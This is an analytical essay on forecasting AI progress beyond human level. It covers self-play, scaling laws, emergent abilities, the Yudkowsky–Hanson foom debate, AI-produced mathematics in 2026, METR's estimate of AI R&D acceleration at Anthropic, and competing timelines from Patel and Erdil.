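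This is a reasonable answer where research is limited mainly by thinking. It works less well where researchers have to wait for experiments or new factories, as the report acknowledges, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies fully there.

Thorstad's case is therefore a serious objection to Good's intelligence explosion, but not much of one to the extension argument. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and the step from AI to AI+ could be that small.

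### Do human examples set a ceiling?

Learning from human examples could limit a method to human level for a reason Chalmers didn't consider. A system that learns to predict what people write scores best by writing what people would write. If it reaches human level by copying people, more copying may not take it further. Chalmers's reply that stopping at human level would be a coincidence would then fail.

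Self-play is the best-studied test of this objection. Imitation alone held a Go network back. The first AlphaGo also began with human games, but it then trained by self-play and, with the help of search, beat Lee Sedol. Human examples limited only the systems that learned from nothing else. Today's leading language models are similarly trained first on human text and then on their own attempts.

Outside games, the same method needs several things that Go supplied for free:

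- **Many cheap attempts.** A system that learns to run a factory or treat patients gets far fewer attempts than a Go program, unless someone builds an accurate simulator.
- **A way to do better by thinking longer.** AlphaGo Zero had its search to learn from. When a model trains repeatedly on its own unimproved output, it can stop improving or even get worse, as Genewein and colleagues note.
- **An evaluator that works above human level.** The rules of Go judge a champion's game as reliably as a beginner's. A person who grades essays or business plans may not recognise one that is better than any person could write, and may prefer one that only looks better.
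- **Problems of the right difficulty.** Without an equally strong opponent, someone or something has to keep supplying problems that the system can solve some of the time.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify an argument that no person has thought of. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in one batch, many with proofs written in Lean. OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Models that began by learning from human text found results that no human had found, so human text doesn't firmly limit what models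 can find where answers can be checked.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) is a more modest step beyond board games. It trained on a huge range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated world, and the training procedure chose which ones to use next. The simulator still gave it exact scores and many quick attempts, so its results are weak evidence about tasks that offer neither.

A subtler version of the objection concerns concepts instead of answers. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind report's authors, proposes that an "abstraction barrier" prevents models trained on human writing from forming fundamentally new concepts from raw observation, though they can recombine human ones. In the report, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model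 would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

This is a thought experiment, so its result is only a guess. It also sets an unfair standard, since no individual person got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. That took generations of people with instruments and experiments. Researchers found chess concepts in AlphaZero's network that grandmasters didn't have but could learn, which is some evidence against the barrier. But people had already described chess in terms of pieces, squares and legal moves, and the recent proofs likewise answer questions that people had stated. It is still an open question whether a machine can work out for itself which concepts to use in a new area of the physical world.

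If Lerchner is right, the barrier may slow AI down more than it stops it. A machine could propose new concepts quickly but would have to test them against the world, which takes time when the test depends on a chemical reaction or a growing organism.

### Routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues consider what could happen after AI reaches human level. By human level they mean roughly the ability of a median person on most mental tasks. They set the bar for superintelligence far higher. On virtually any problem, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on that one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They describe four routes from one to the other, and several could operate at once:

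| Route | How it could pass human level | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Good human text may run out this decade, and costs keep rising |
| New methods | Changes such as continual learning, or a replacement for today's networks | Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come |
| Groups of AI systems | Many systems divide up work as a company or a research field does | Copies of one model may add little to one another |
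| Recursive improvement | AI systems improve the code, data or organisation of later ones | Evaluators may not improve as fast as the systems they score |

Only scaling and new methods resemble Chalmers's extension of a method. Groups of systems could pass human level even if no single system does. Once a company has one system that works as well as a person, it can run millions of copies, have them work at many times human speed, and let them share what they learn. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI as a whole is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, even if individual systems do. Chalmers's definition excludes gains that come from speed alone, but in his 2012 reply he wrote that they could amount to almost the same thing. He imagined a being that does in one second what took hundreds of brilliant scientists on the Manhattan Project five years.

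A system can improve recursively without rewriting its own program. AlphaZero improved by producing better games to learn from, while its learning procedure stayed the same throughout training. Genewein and colleagues see the same process when a language model spends extra computation on an answer and a later model trains on the result. They warn that any such loop may stall or degenerate unless its evaluators keep pace, and that nobody yet has a fast, general way to score work that is better than people can do.

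## What self-taught systems teach about predicting AI progress

Predicting when learning machines might pass human level involves three forecasts: how well a known method will score with more computing power, which abilities a system will have at that score, and when machines will start to do well in a field they now handle badly. Researchers have become fairly good at the first forecast, but their record on the other two is much worse.

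### Predicting a score

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a system's performance to its computing power, data or model size. Researchers train a series of small systems, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a larger system will perform before paying to train it.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for self-play. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, so Jones could make the game harder in regular steps. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and rated them on an Elo scale on which perfect play is zero. Over most of the range, the best rating for a given amount of training was roughly

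Elo = 510 · log₁₀C − 430 · n − 4,400

where C is the number of operations used in training and n is the width of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of about −620, and perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Each extra row multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Curves fitted to results on the small boards predicted results on larger ones well. Ratings rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether they would jump when a network hit on some key insight. A network trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago.

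The formula fails at both extremes of training. A network with too little training plays no better than at random, so its rating can't be used to predict when it will start to improve, and no amount of training can take a network beyond perfect play. Ratings can also fail to reflect weaknesses like the one that let poor players beat KataGo, a superhuman program.

Most tasks have no opponent to provide a rating. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) calculated Elo ratings for two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, by having pairs of trained agents play the same levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. They then fitted a scaling law to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 100 times as much computation. At 100 times, the agents' ratings were about 80 points below the prediction in both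 games, which changes the expected share of wins by about 11 percentage points. In-game scores were much harder to predict. But Elo ratings only compare agents with one another, so they don't measure what the better agent can do.

### Curves with a ceiling

For reinforcement learning on language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve:

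R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with computation C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, training with a quarter of C_mid brings 20% of the possible gain, C_mid brings 50%, and four times C_mid brings 80%.

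The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely.

They also found that the ceiling depends on details of the training method. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Some methods that performed better early on had lower ceilings than the alternatives. So you can't use the curve to predict a company's results if you know only how much computation it will buy.

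The predictions were for 1,000 problems held back from the collection the model trained on. Performance on other tests is less predictable. Some runs with small batches kept improving on the held-back problems but stagnated on other tests. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved mathematics at several levels of difficulty but hardly helped with anything else.

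The ceiling is also hard to find before training reaches it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that the S-curve flattens only after very long training, and uses a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time the computation doubles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two formulas on Qwen models. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. By step 350, with nearly twice the computation, a model trained on mathematics had stayed closer to the simpler formula, which has no ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

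Two formulas can therefore fit the same data almost perfectly even though one predicts that progress will stop and the other predicts that it will continue. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats such equations as a way to interpret results and questions whether they are universal laws, because better data or a better evaluator can raise the ceiling.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

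Even a correct forecast of a system's average score doesn't show which tasks it will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues made this problem famous in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

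Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then the chance for one step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
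|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that gets half the steps right would probably fail every task on a 100-task test and appear to have no ability. When its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, it improved smoothly. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly.

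This is a convincing explanation of many jumps, and Wei and colleagues had mentioned the possibility themselves. But someone who hires an agent for a ten-step task doesn't get partial credit either, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the improvement behind it is gradual. To predict the jump, a forecaster has to know how many steps the task has, how accurate the model will be on each, and how often it will correct its own mistakes. In the table, a model with 90% accuracy per step that learns to correct half of its errors goes from a 35% chance of completing the task to a 60% chance.

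Some changes in performance don't seem to come from how tests are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, even under smooth scoring rules, performance on several tests stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

Zheng and colleagues found that agents playing the game Craftax first learned to fight enemies, which is fairly easy. With more training, the agents learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting on the way because they no longer needed to. During this switch, a smaller network temporarily did better than a larger one because it could play more games with the same computation. The overall rating still followed a simple law fairly well, but nobody could have inferred these changes in skill from it.

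### The forecasts for Go

Forecasts of when machines would master a new field have been both too early and too late. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years after that deadline.

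For Go, by contrast, people expected progress to take longer than it did. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year. At that rate, they would pass the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

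Bostrom's figure was a reasonable extension of the trend. The programs behind the trend evaluated positions mostly by playing random games from them, and they improved at a steady rate with more computing power. AlphaGo added deep neural networks, so the old trend no longer applied. Scaling laws have the same weakness, because researchers can use them to predict what a method will do but not when someone will find a better one.

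In an October 2017 comment on an essay about AlphaGo Zero, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed some of the properties that made Go suitable for the program's new method: a limited set of moves, no chance or hidden information, and a clear winner. He expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes. Another commenter, gjm, doubted this because counting pieces is a quick and fairly good way to judge a chess position and leaves more time for search. He suspected that the best chess program might not use a neural network at all.

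AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months later. gjm replied that the result was only just consistent with his view, once he allowed for AlphaZero's much faster hardware. Stockfish's developers settled the matter in 2020 by adding a small neural network, which made the program considerably stronger. Mowshowitz's list was therefore a good guide to where the method would work next, but it would have been little help in predicting when, since Go had had all the properties on it for thousands of years.

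### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The essay that Mowshowitz was commenting on came from an argument about how fast AI will advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated this since 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours, a scenario the two called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many companies and to spread across the economy.

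Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had a simpler design than its predecessors, used none of the human knowledge about Go built up over centuries, and played better as a result. One laboratory had built it without buying specialised parts from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted this, and had lost money by betting against such fast gains.

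He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can teach itself. He replied that people had the same rules to learn from and still needed centuries.

Hanson answered that the program was a new tool of a familiar kind. Computers have long had simple, general methods that get superhuman results, such as those for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. These had not brought anyone close to human-level AI, because most valuable software combines many such tools in complicated ways. So one more simple tool was little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. He compared a Go program to a single product, which can improve suddenly, and general AI to a nation's economy, which rarely improves that way. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

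Hanson was right that success at one game with exact rules can't show that the same approach will work on everything else. But later developments supported Yudkowsky's view that simple methods matter. A single kind of network, trained to predict text and then improved by reinforcement learning, now writes software, proves theorems and answers questions on almost any subject. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented that much of what Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-3, which had beaten many specialised programs with a simple design and a great deal of computation. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

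Yudkowsky's claim about human knowledge has held up less well. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games, but the systems that became general began by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013. It found Yudkowsky right that Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, was a dead end, and that AI would come before brain emulation. But it judged Hanson's predictions slightly better overall. Hanson had expected designs to converge, so that improvements and learned knowledge would pass easily between projects. He had also put more weight on computing power than Yudkowsky, who thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's.

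No AI project has yet pulled far ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo estimated GPT-3's lead at a year or two, and in 2026 rival companies have sometimes announced the same breakthrough within days or hours of each other.

### Why mathematics, and why 2026?

Simon and Newell's forecast about theorems came true more than half a century late, and on a larger scale than they imagined. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts mentioned earlier, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Later that month, it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

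On November 23 the two companies also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, appeared the same month. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

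The usual explanation is that proof checkers such as Lean can evaluate mathematical proofs exactly. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with Lean versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. AlphaProof had already shown in 2024 that a model can learn from Lean's feedback.

The explanation doesn't account for the timing, however. Lean dates from 2013 and other proof checkers from the 1960s, so exact checking was available for decades before machines could make much use of it. Progress also required models that had learned a great deal of mathematics from people. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on.

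Exact checking also doesn't explain which problems the model made progress on. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. A checker can judge a proof of any of the others just as exactly, and P versus NP is still open too.

Formal checking also isn't essential when a discovery is made. Only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. In another case, three researchers posted a faster algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. They said that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model and that they verified, simplified and explained them. A Lean proof shows that a result is right,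 but not how the model learned to find it.

So exact checking helps explain why AI advanced early in mathematics and why people can trust the results, but a forecaster would also have needed to know how good the models would become. In a 2022 post about a bet, two well-informed people put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8% (Paul Christiano) and at least 16% (Yudkowsky). Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with proofs written in ordinary language.

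The set of checkable fields can also grow. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to turn the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 15,000 pages long, into a form a computer could check. If such translation becomes easy in other fields, today's list of checkable fields will soon be out of date.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

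All these forecasts become harder if AI changes the speed of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

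Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on METR's main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

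METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

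Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but not on this study, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats progress as the combined result of more training computation and better software. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from software. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast. Cotra also assumes that discoveries depend equally on researchers' work and on computation for experiments, so output grows with the square root of each. Tripling the pace of discovery with the same computation then takes nine times as much work.

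The answer depends heavily on which of METR's figures is right. On the same assumptions, the calculation gives:

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software | Increase in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3, so the implied increase in researchers' work ranges from under threefold to twenty-fivefold. Cotra settles on about tenfold, partly because discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if better models keep speeding up the research that produces them, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential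 RSI in 2027*, reads the report similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

That extrapolation rests on about one year of faster growth at one company. As the language-model curves show, a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising can fit the same early data, so such a short record may reveal little about later growth. People may also decide to slow AI development. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress while METR was still working.

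Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computation and organisational investment.

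By late November the company's account had changed. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements can both be true if the effect grew quickly or if AI speeds up parts of the work without yet changing the overall rate. But the October finding deserves more weight as evidence about that period because it came from measurements, while the November statement came from an interview.

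Google DeepMind's result doesn't refute METR's either. The two organizations used different indexes, and AI may help one of them more than the other. Both results come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they show little about other tasks.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

The results in mathematics have already changed some people's minds. On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

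Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much longer timeline. He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. In an earlier essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he had argued that AI research depends on growing amounts of computation as well as ideas, so automating the researchers would not be enough to cause an explosion.

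The two forecasts are about different events. An AI could match the best researchers years before machines do every job, and Erdil's 20% allows for an outcome close to what Patel expects. They still disagree about how widely the lesson from mathematics applies.

Patel's case is strongest for AI research. Much of that work has a measurable result, such as how quickly a model trains or how well it scores. But testing an idea about training a large model can require thousands of processors for weeks, whereas checking a proof attempt takes little computation. His forecast for every field by 2030 needs more support, because many experts work on problems where attempts are slow and nobody has a reliable way to score the results.

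Erdil's forecast has a different weakness, in that it assumes progress will continue at the old rate. The same assumption made ten more years a sensible forecast for Go in 2014, but a new method made that forecast wrong within two. METR's finding gives reason to doubt that the old rate still applies, even without a new method. Erdil's median will look too late if the speed-up at Anthropic grows during 2027 and extends to work without clear answers, but if it stays near 1.4 and confined to well-specified tasks, Patel's dates will look too early.
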